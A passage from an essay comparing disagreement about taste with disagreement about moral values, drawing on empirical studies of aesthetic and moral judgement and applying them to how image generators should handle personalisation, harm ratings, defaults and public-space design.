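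Hume draws a similar line in literary criticism. He thinks readers should accept princesses who fetch water from a spring, just as they accept the ruffs in old portraits. But if a poet presents cruelty without a sign of disapproval, Hume counts it as a real flaw in the poem. He excuses the poet because of the age the poet lived in, but still can't enjoy the work.

These reasons explain why people resist moral relativism, but they don't refute it. A relativist can condemn slavery even in societies that approved of it, because her own perspective condemns it everywhere. But she can't say that a slave owner was mistaken by a standard independent of both their perspectives. Realists think that such a standard exists and that moral criticism requires it.

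### What people say about right and wrong answers

Psychologists have tested whether non-philosophers make the same distinction. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. One was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and another was that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton.

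In the first experiment, students marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. In the second, which also included five theology students, they said whether it could have a correct answer. The researchers then picked statements on which a student had a firm view, told the student that someone else disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether both might be free of error. A statement scored 3 if the student treated it as having a right answer and thought the other person mistaken, 2 for only one of these, and 1 for neither. The averages were:

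| Kind of statement | First experiment (50 people) | Second experiment (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

So students treated ethics much more like fact than like taste. Confidence doesn't explain the gap, because they also agreed strongly with many taste statements and still called them opinions.

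However, answers varied widely between moral issues, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 61% of students called it true that the bank robbery was bad. But 92% treated the statement about abortion as an opinion, as did 90% for assisted death and 94% for stem cell research. The average for taste statements was 91%, so by this measure the students treated contested moral questions much like questions of taste in singers and painters.

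People may mean different things by "opinion" in ethics and in taste. Someone can call her view of abortion an opinion because she knows that others reject it, and still campaign to change the law, but few people would do the same over their view of Sinatra. But the table probably overstates the general gap between ethics and taste, because choosing statements on which students had firm views favours topics like robbery over topics like abortion.

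*Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports two later studies in which people again treated ethics as almost as objective as physical fact and clearly more objective than taste. Younger participants treated ethics as less objective than older participants did. Moss et al. (2025) cite evidence that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative.

The philosopher James Beebe describes a 2012 follow-up by Goodwin and Darley in which people treated a moral claim as more objective if they thought others agreed with it. They also treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds. The contrast between claims about robbery and claims about singers may therefore come partly from how widely people condemn robbery.

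Not every study finds that most people are moral objectivists. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes one in which two characters disagreed about whether an act was morally bad. Participants did not overwhelmingly answer that one of the characters had to be wrong, and those who were more open to new experiences were more likely to answer that neither had to be wrong.

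In the largest study of beauty, Cova and colleagues questioned 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each participant described something very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other was not, while 41% said that both were correct and 52% that neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in this situation. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia.

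The wording may have encouraged these answers, since "I find it beautiful" could describe only the speaker's own reaction. In a follow-up with 214 Americans, 13% thought that only one person was correct about a painting, compared with 70% for a dispute about whether a distant tower was round. When the researchers changed the wording to "this painting is beautiful" in another group, the figure for the painting rose to 23%. That is still far below the 70% for the tower, though the tower figure suggests that the question misses some people who think there is a right answer.

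### What people do when they argue

Cova and colleagues conclude that ordinary people don't have the belief that Hume and Kant set out to explain. In *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, Contesi, Terrone and colleagues object that the puzzle is a conflict between what people say about taste and what they do, such as arguing about films and deferring to experts, rather than between two stated beliefs. A survey in which people say that taste is subjective confirms only the first half of the puzzle, because it doesn't test their behavior. The paper compares such people to those who sincerely reject racism but pass over job applicants with Black-sounding names.

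In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz asked 241 Americans whether they had ever said or thought that one person had better taste than another, and 93% had. But when those people defined good taste, a quarter of them essentially described it as liking what they themselves liked. Talk of good taste is therefore weak evidence that people believe in a standard independent of themselves.

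Arguments about art don't require such a belief either. Cova and colleagues suggest that someone defending a painting may be pointing out features in the hope that the other person will come to see it her way. They add that people may criticise bad taste because of what it reveals about someone's character. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to observe real arguments, for example to see whether people give up once they learn that the other person has noticed all the same features.

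### Why one has to see for oneself

Some philosophers look for the difference in how people form judgements. Richard Wollheim's "acquaintance principle" holds that a judgement of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience and can rarely pass from one person to another. If a trusted friend tells a man that a museum in Madrid closes at eight and that one of its paintings is beautiful, he can repeat the closing time as something he knows. But if he says that the painting is beautiful, people will assume he has seen it.

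Pessimists about aesthetic testimony (learning about beauty from what other people say) explain this in two ways. Some think testimony can't provide knowledge of beauty. Others think it can, but that a norm of aesthetic judgement forbids relying on it. Optimists reply that the man does learn that the painting is beautiful, just as a good review can give someone a sensible reason to buy a ticket. They think his announcement is odd only because it implies he has seen the painting.

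Wollheim contrasted aesthetic judgement with moral knowledge, but the contrast is less clear than he suggested. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so also seems to lack something, though she can make up for it by understanding the reasons, perhaps without visiting a slaughterhouse. The man in the museum would still need to see the painting, even if someone gave him a list of reasons.

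C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), explains the norm against deferring to experts about art by what people want from art. Someone solving a crossword tries to find the right answers, but copying them from the back of the book defeats the purpose. Similarly, people try to judge a novel correctly because trying makes them read it closely, and they value that reading. Experts may well be right about the novel, but people who defer to them miss out on reading it closely themselves.

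On this account, people can have good reason to judge art for themselves even if there are facts about beauty. The account also suggests that morality is different. A doctor deciding whether to stop a patient's treatment should get the decision right, and if she gets it wrong, having enjoyed thinking it through doesn't make up for the mistake.

### Would it be better if everyone agreed?

If everyone should try to meet the standard set by good critics, then ideally everyone would meet it. In 2010, Levinson worried that if everyone became an ideal critic, people might lose the individual tastes that make them who they are, and he proposed several solutions. Nick Riggle replies in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* that these solutions fail and that the problem may not be real. Riggle has also argued against the ideal itself, saying that trying to respond to everything of value could weaken a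 person's love for particular works and her own style.

In *Only a Promise of Happiness* (2007), Alexander Nehamas finds it bleak to imagine a world where everyone loves the same things, because people develop a character partly through what they come to love. Katai, in a thesis on Hume, Bourdieu and Nehamas, infers from this that critics can encourage different interpretations and evaluations without establishing a single standard.

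The contrast between taste and values is sharpest for rules about how people may treat each other, and much weaker for people's ideals for their own lives. Few people would find it bleak if everyone agreed that slavery is wrong, but a world in which everyone agreed on whether to put family or career first might well be poorer.

### Which differences depend on a theory?

We need a contested theory to say whether Olivia or Felicity is mistaken, and also to say whether every moral dispute has a right answer. A realist about both taste and morality can say that the two kinds of disagreement are alike in this respect, and so can a relativist about both. Philosophers also disagree about the value of variety in taste. Kant's account implies that when people disagree about beauty, someone has failed to respond as she ought, while Nehamas welcomes the difference.

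The views do agree about liking, as distinct from judging. Hume allows for differences in temperament, Kant for differences in what people find agreeable, and a realist can accept that two people enjoy different paintings without either having a false belief. Someone who prefers muted colours doesn't have to correct that preference because others prefer vivid ones. None of these views makes a liking immune to moral criticism, though. Someone may be right that she finds racist jokes funny, and other people can still object to what her enjoyment reveals about her.

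Whatever theory of truth is correct, disagreements about taste and values often differ in who has to live with the judgement. People can usually follow their own tastes side by side, while a rule about violence or theft has to bind people who reject it. This difference has exceptions. A town with room for one statue has to choose between tastes, and a vegetarian can follow her moral ideal at home without anyone else having to share it.

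## Should generative media treat taste differently from values?

A developer can choose how a generator should handle aesthetic disagreement without deciding whether beauty is objective. It is more useful to ask who will have to see or hear the output.

### Private pictures and common rules

A generator can give vivid pictures to some users and muted ones to others, because one person's picture takes nothing away from anyone else. This holds even if some tastes are better than others.

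Suppose 60% of users think the generator should refuse to make fake nude images of real people, and 40% think it should comply. Letting each user choose would be unfair, because the person in the image suffers no matter who requested it, and the users most eager to make such images would choose the permissive setting. The rule therefore has to be the same for every user.

A common rule also needs someone with the authority to make it. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving an AI system its values: crowdsourcing, training on raters' preferences, and "constitutional AI", in which developers write principles for the system to follow. They concluded that none gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree (MINT, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, 2025). A picture made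 for private use hardly needs such legitimacy, since the user asked for it and can reject it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan proposes having many AI systems that serve different ends, each within standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. This arrangement could accommodate both taste and values. For an image generator, the standards would limit harm, and taste could vary freely within those limits. Deciding where to set the limits is difficult, because people disagree about harm too.

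### Raters who disagree about harm

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement with a dataset called DIVE, built from 1,000 generated images and their prompts from an earlier contest for finding unsafe outputs. Of these, 450 concerned bias or stereotypes, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each image received about 32 ratings from people in 20 to 30 of the groups. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

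When Rastogi and colleagues had people rate the harmfulness of images, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.24. The comparable figures from the Vienna study of taste were roughly 0.16 for abstract paintings and 0.45 for faces, so the level of agreement alone doesn't show whether people are disagreeing about harm or looks. But Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably agree more about the harmfulness of ordinary outputs.

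The groups differed slightly. When a Black rater and a White rater judged the same image, the Black rater reported more personal harm about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, agreeing with each other 39% more than with everyone else. If their agreement with others was near the overall level of 0.24, their agreement with each other was still only about 0.33.

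Even small differences can change which images a developer blocks. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They counted an image if, in at least half of the draws, the group found it unsafe and the others found it safe. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images met this condition, or about 6% for each group. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because an image that each side found unsafe half of the time would meet the condition in only a quarter of the draws.

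A developer who ignores these groups will miss harms that they notice, but giving every group a veto would block too many harmless images. If each of 30 groups independently flagged 5% of harmless images by mistake, 79% of harmless images would get at least one flag. Real groups' mistakes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would remain too high. The developer still needs a common rule, and has to consider whom an image could hurt as well as how many people dislike it.

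Some harm can be handled like taste. Someone who finds blood upsetting can filter it out without restricting another user illustrating a war novel. But a user who doesn't mind an ethnic stereotype can't accept it on behalf of the people it degrades. Users should therefore be able to tighten limits for themselves, but not loosen limits that protect others. DIVE's second question doesn't settle what those limits should be, because it is about how other viewers would react, not whether an image damages somebody's reputation or safety.

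Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether a small open AI model could replace the raters. When they told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, its ratings correlated with that group's at about 0.23, compared with 0.02 without the instruction. A correlation of 0.23 is too low to justify using the model in place of the people a rule is meant to protect.

### When a private taste affects other people

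The case for giving everyone what they like is weaker when many people receive the same picture, or when the picture shows someone other than the user. Defaults are a common example, because someone who asks for "a doctor" leaves the doctor's age, sex and skin colour to the generator. If nearly every user gets a White doctor, people from other groups hardly appear as doctors, even if no single picture wrongs anyone and no user wanted that result. The reward models described earlier that turned many non-White faces White could produce such a default, and a developer who treats their scores as pure taste may not notice.

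Defaults raise a different problem when they override a clear request. Guo and colleagues argue that a generator that beautifies a deliberately ugly picture puts developers' values above the user's autonomy. Although the look may be a matter of taste, whether the user gets to choose it is a question of values. Developers can avoid much of this problem by offering varied pictures when a prompt is vague and following the prompt when it is specific.

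Taste in faces is harder to treat as a private matter, because it is also a taste in how people should look. A novelist may want slim characters with perfect skin, but if a generator gives everyone such faces, viewers may come to expect them of real people. The high agreement about faces in the earlier experiments doesn't prevent this. When raters agree, a reward model can push faces strongly in one direction, and the few who object will have little influence on the score. Preference ratings can't show whether generated portraits change how people see themselves, so researchers would have to study viewers over time.

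The people most affected by how a picture portrays their culture may not be users of the model. A user abroad may prefer a quaint village to the modern town where people actually live, and a personalised model would learn to give her one. People from the town can better judge whether the picture misrepresents them, though they won't all agree. In the ten-country study discussed earlier, agreement between raters within a single country was often barely above chance. Developers therefore need judgements from several local people rather than just one, and should expect to accept more than one picture.

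Films also reach many people, but a director can follow her own taste because viewers who dislike the result can watch something else. A generator could give each viewer a different version, but friends who had seen different endings couldn't argue about whether the ending worked. Some viewers value seeing the same film as their friends more than having every shot suit them.

### A square that everyone has to use

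People can't easily avoid a public square that lies between their home and the bus stop. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (*LIVS*, 2025) tuned an image generator to help residents and planners in Montreal picture such places. They worked with 30 community organisations over two years. Participants proposed 634 ideas about good public spaces and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

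Eighteen people then compared pairs of images made by Stable Diffusion XL. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and moved a slider towards the better image on each criterion, or left it in the middle if they had no preference. This produced 37,710 usable comparisons. The tuning method, DPO, needs one winner per pair, so Mushkani and colleagues took a majority vote across the three criteria.

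This step can erase a serious objection. Suppose a rater prefers the left design for a square on five of six criteria because it has shade, benches and flowers. The right design wins only on accessibility, because it has a ramp. Whichever three criteria she sees, the left design wins at least two of them, so the ramp never affects the training label. If the right design also wins on safety, it gets the label in only 4 of the 20 possible sets of three, although it is better on a third of the criteria.

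The tuned generator drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not consistently add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. The voting method may be partly responsible, or the original generator may have drawn these features too rarely for raters to reward them. Either way, wheelchair users can't use seating they can't reach, so planners could make step-free access a requirement and let residents vote on the rest.

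In the final test, residents preferred the tuned generator in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A developer who left out the neutral votes could report a win rate of 70%, but residents preferred the tuned generator in only a third of all comparisons. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a later account of the project, explains that the researchers excluded neutral votes from training but kept them for evaluation and for decisions about governance.

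Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, treats the neutral votes as a sign that residents need to discuss the issue before anyone optimises for an answer. This makes sense if a resident is torn between two designs, but less sense if she can't see a difference between them. Neutral votes were more common for inclusivity and diversity, and some participants said that subtle or symbolic features didn't always stand out in the images. In such cases, a written plan might help more than a discussion of the pictures.

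Discussion can still narrow some disagreements, which adding up votes can't do. In related studies of Montreal streets, with 12 and 28 participants, Mushkani found that people agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, though disagreements remained. People seldom need to discuss private taste this way, but a city has good reason to hold such discussions when it can build only one square.

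It also has reason to involve more people, because eighteen raters can't represent a city of about two million, however carefully chosen. Two participants who joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference for the tuned generator. Two people are weak evidence, but residents who had no part in the project might well react the same way.

### Should a generator ever go against people's taste?

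In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that AI should not follow human aesthetic values completely. People who discuss alignment usually focus on moral values, but they speak of human values in general, which include aesthetic ones. Helliwell thinks AI could be misaligned with these too, and that some misalignment would be welcome. She offers this as support for the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate view that AI should align with some human values but not with every preference.

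She explains her reasons in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*. If AI always gave people the art they thought they wanted, they could miss work like Van Gogh's, which became widely admired only later. AI might also lead people to value new qualities. Early image generators drew extra fingers and misplaced facial features, and some artists became interested in these strange errors because a human would not have made them.

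One of the hosts suggested that new art may only broaden people's understanding of values they already have, such as beauty. If so, AI could be fully aligned with those deeper values and still surprise people. Helliwell doesn't rule this out, but doubts that a system could find values that people are unaware of and don't reveal in their behaviour.

She doesn't extend this freedom to ethics. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy restaurants where they eat in the dark, and makes the experience more lasting by permanently damaging their sight. This might be creative, but it would be terrible. Her argument also treats taste and values differently, because it allows AI to depart from people's tastes but not from their moral values.

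Li (2026) draws a similar lesson from art history in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The Salon was the official art exhibition in Paris, and its jury favoured polished academic painting. Li argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic work. That score would have matched opinion at the time but undervalued a painting that later generations admire.

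According to Li, Impressionism, Cubism, the Bauhaus and every other movement that overturned an established taste were rejected at first. Tuning on present preferences suppresses work that meets such rejection, so it could prevent new movements from forming. Li accepts that not all artistic revolutions began this way, since patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance.

The general claim is almost true by definition, because a movement that overturns an established taste will displease people who hold that taste. *Olympia* is also an awkward example, because the Salon's jury accepted it in 1865, although many critics and visitors mocked it.

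A more serious problem is that most disliked work never becomes admired. Suppose viewers dislike 5,000 of 10,000 new pictures, and later generations admire ten of the 10,000, including eight that were disliked at first. The disliked pictures are four times as likely as the others to become admired, but 99.8% of them never do. A generator that tried to provoke dislike would mostly produce pictures that nobody wants, now or later.

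Users also make things for immediate use. A father making a birthday invitation wants one that his daughter will like this week, and critics' approval in fifty years would not help him.

Both arguments are more convincing as reasons to keep generators flexible. Li proposes that the human supply an unusual constraint for the generator to respond to, which works only if the generator follows unusual prompts. Personalisation could also help, since a new style may have a few early admirers whose ratings would count for little in a pooled score. But a model of someone's current taste may never show her a style she would learn to love.

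### What personalisation might do to taste

A personalised model often learns from reactions to pictures that an earlier version selected. If it infers early that a user likes dark forests, it may show her so few beaches that she can't correct it. A service that shows four pictures at a time could reserve one place for something outside her profile. If she dislikes that picture, she still has three others to choose from.

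People can also come to like what is available. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences can adapt to constrained circumstances and so may not reflect what people would ideally want. Sen was mainly concerned with poverty, a far harsher constraint than a narrow choice of pictures, but the same caution applies to ratings. If users have seen only one style, their high scores don't show that they would choose it over the alternatives.

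*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how other people's choices affect which songs become popular. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, visited a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, where they could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

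The researchers randomly divided the people who saw these counts into eight "worlds", each showing counts from its own members only. Every song started at zero in every world, so the experiment had eight separate runs from the same starting point. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without counts. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment. In the second, each world's page listed its most downloaded songs first.

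In both experiments, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger when the page listed songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the group without counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

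The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each one, because women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. The experiment also measured popularity more directly than taste. The median visitor listened to only one song and downloaded none, so the counts may have mainly influenced which song people tried rather than how much they enjoyed it.

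The experiment gives developers of generators a reason to distrust popularity as a measure of liking. If a gallery puts the most popular pictures first and a developer trains a reward model on the votes, some of what the model learns as majority taste will be an accident of early voting. Using raters who can't see each other's choices avoids this problem, as does training a personalised model only on its user's independent choices. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to shared rankings than to personalisation.

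A score can also change what people aim for. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how someone with a rich or still developing value adopts a simpler version of it, often a number, and lets that version guide her decisions. He gives the example of a couple on holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers. He also cites research on American law schools, which students used to compare by mission, location and character. After a magazine began ranking them, most students seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked one.

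If image software displays an aesthetic score, a user who wants a picture of a rainy street from her childhood might choose the version with the highest score instead of the one that feels right. Similarly, developers who start out wanting beautiful pictures could end up pursuing a higher reward instead.

Nguyen doesn't object to using a score as a rough guide. Someone can count steps to become healthier, check from time to time whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. Similarly, Ban and colleagues noticed that pictures were getting worse as the preference reward rose, so they added other rewards.

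A taste profile could also lead to value capture, if its owner began to think of herself as someone who likes "muted, minimal" pictures and dismissed anything else she enjoyed. *The message hidden within the pattern* describes a broader version of this problem, in which people simplify their values and goals so that machines can satisfy them more easily. Whether taste profiles have this effect is an open empirical question. Letting users edit their profiles should reduce the risk, because value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires adopting the simplified value without adapting it.

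Profiles also put privacy at risk, since even the descriptions that Dang and colleagues built from four past choices were distinctive enough to help identify a user. The benefit may be small, as in the PAMELA experiment, where people only slightly preferred pictures tuned to them over pictures tuned to somebody else. Developers should therefore make profiles optional and let users delete them.

### Matching the method to the people affected

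These arguments support different methods for different outputs:

| Kind of output | Who is affected | How to handle disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or song for private use | Mainly the user | Personalise if the user agrees, and let clear requests override the profile |
| Default for a vague prompt | Everyone who leaves the details open | Offer a range |
| Film, album or game | An audience that can stay away | Settle on one version, which the makers choose |
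| Design for a public space | Everyone who has to use the place | Represent groups, with access as a fixed requirement |
| Faces and bodies in ordinary scenes | Viewers, and people who look different from the default | Offer a range, and follow specific requests |
| Portrayal of a culture | The people portrayed, as well as the user | Represent groups within that culture, and accept several portrayals |
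| Upsetting image that harms no third party | Mainly the viewer | Personalise through optional filters |
| Fake nude image of a real person | The person shown | Settle on one rule that users can't switch off |

A picture can move from one row to another. A café owner may generate a village scene for her kitchen wall and later print it on a billboard, where the villagers will see it. The developer can't predict this when the owner types the prompt. Rules that protect other people therefore have to apply to private pictures too. The owner can ask the villagers about the scene before she puts up the billboard.
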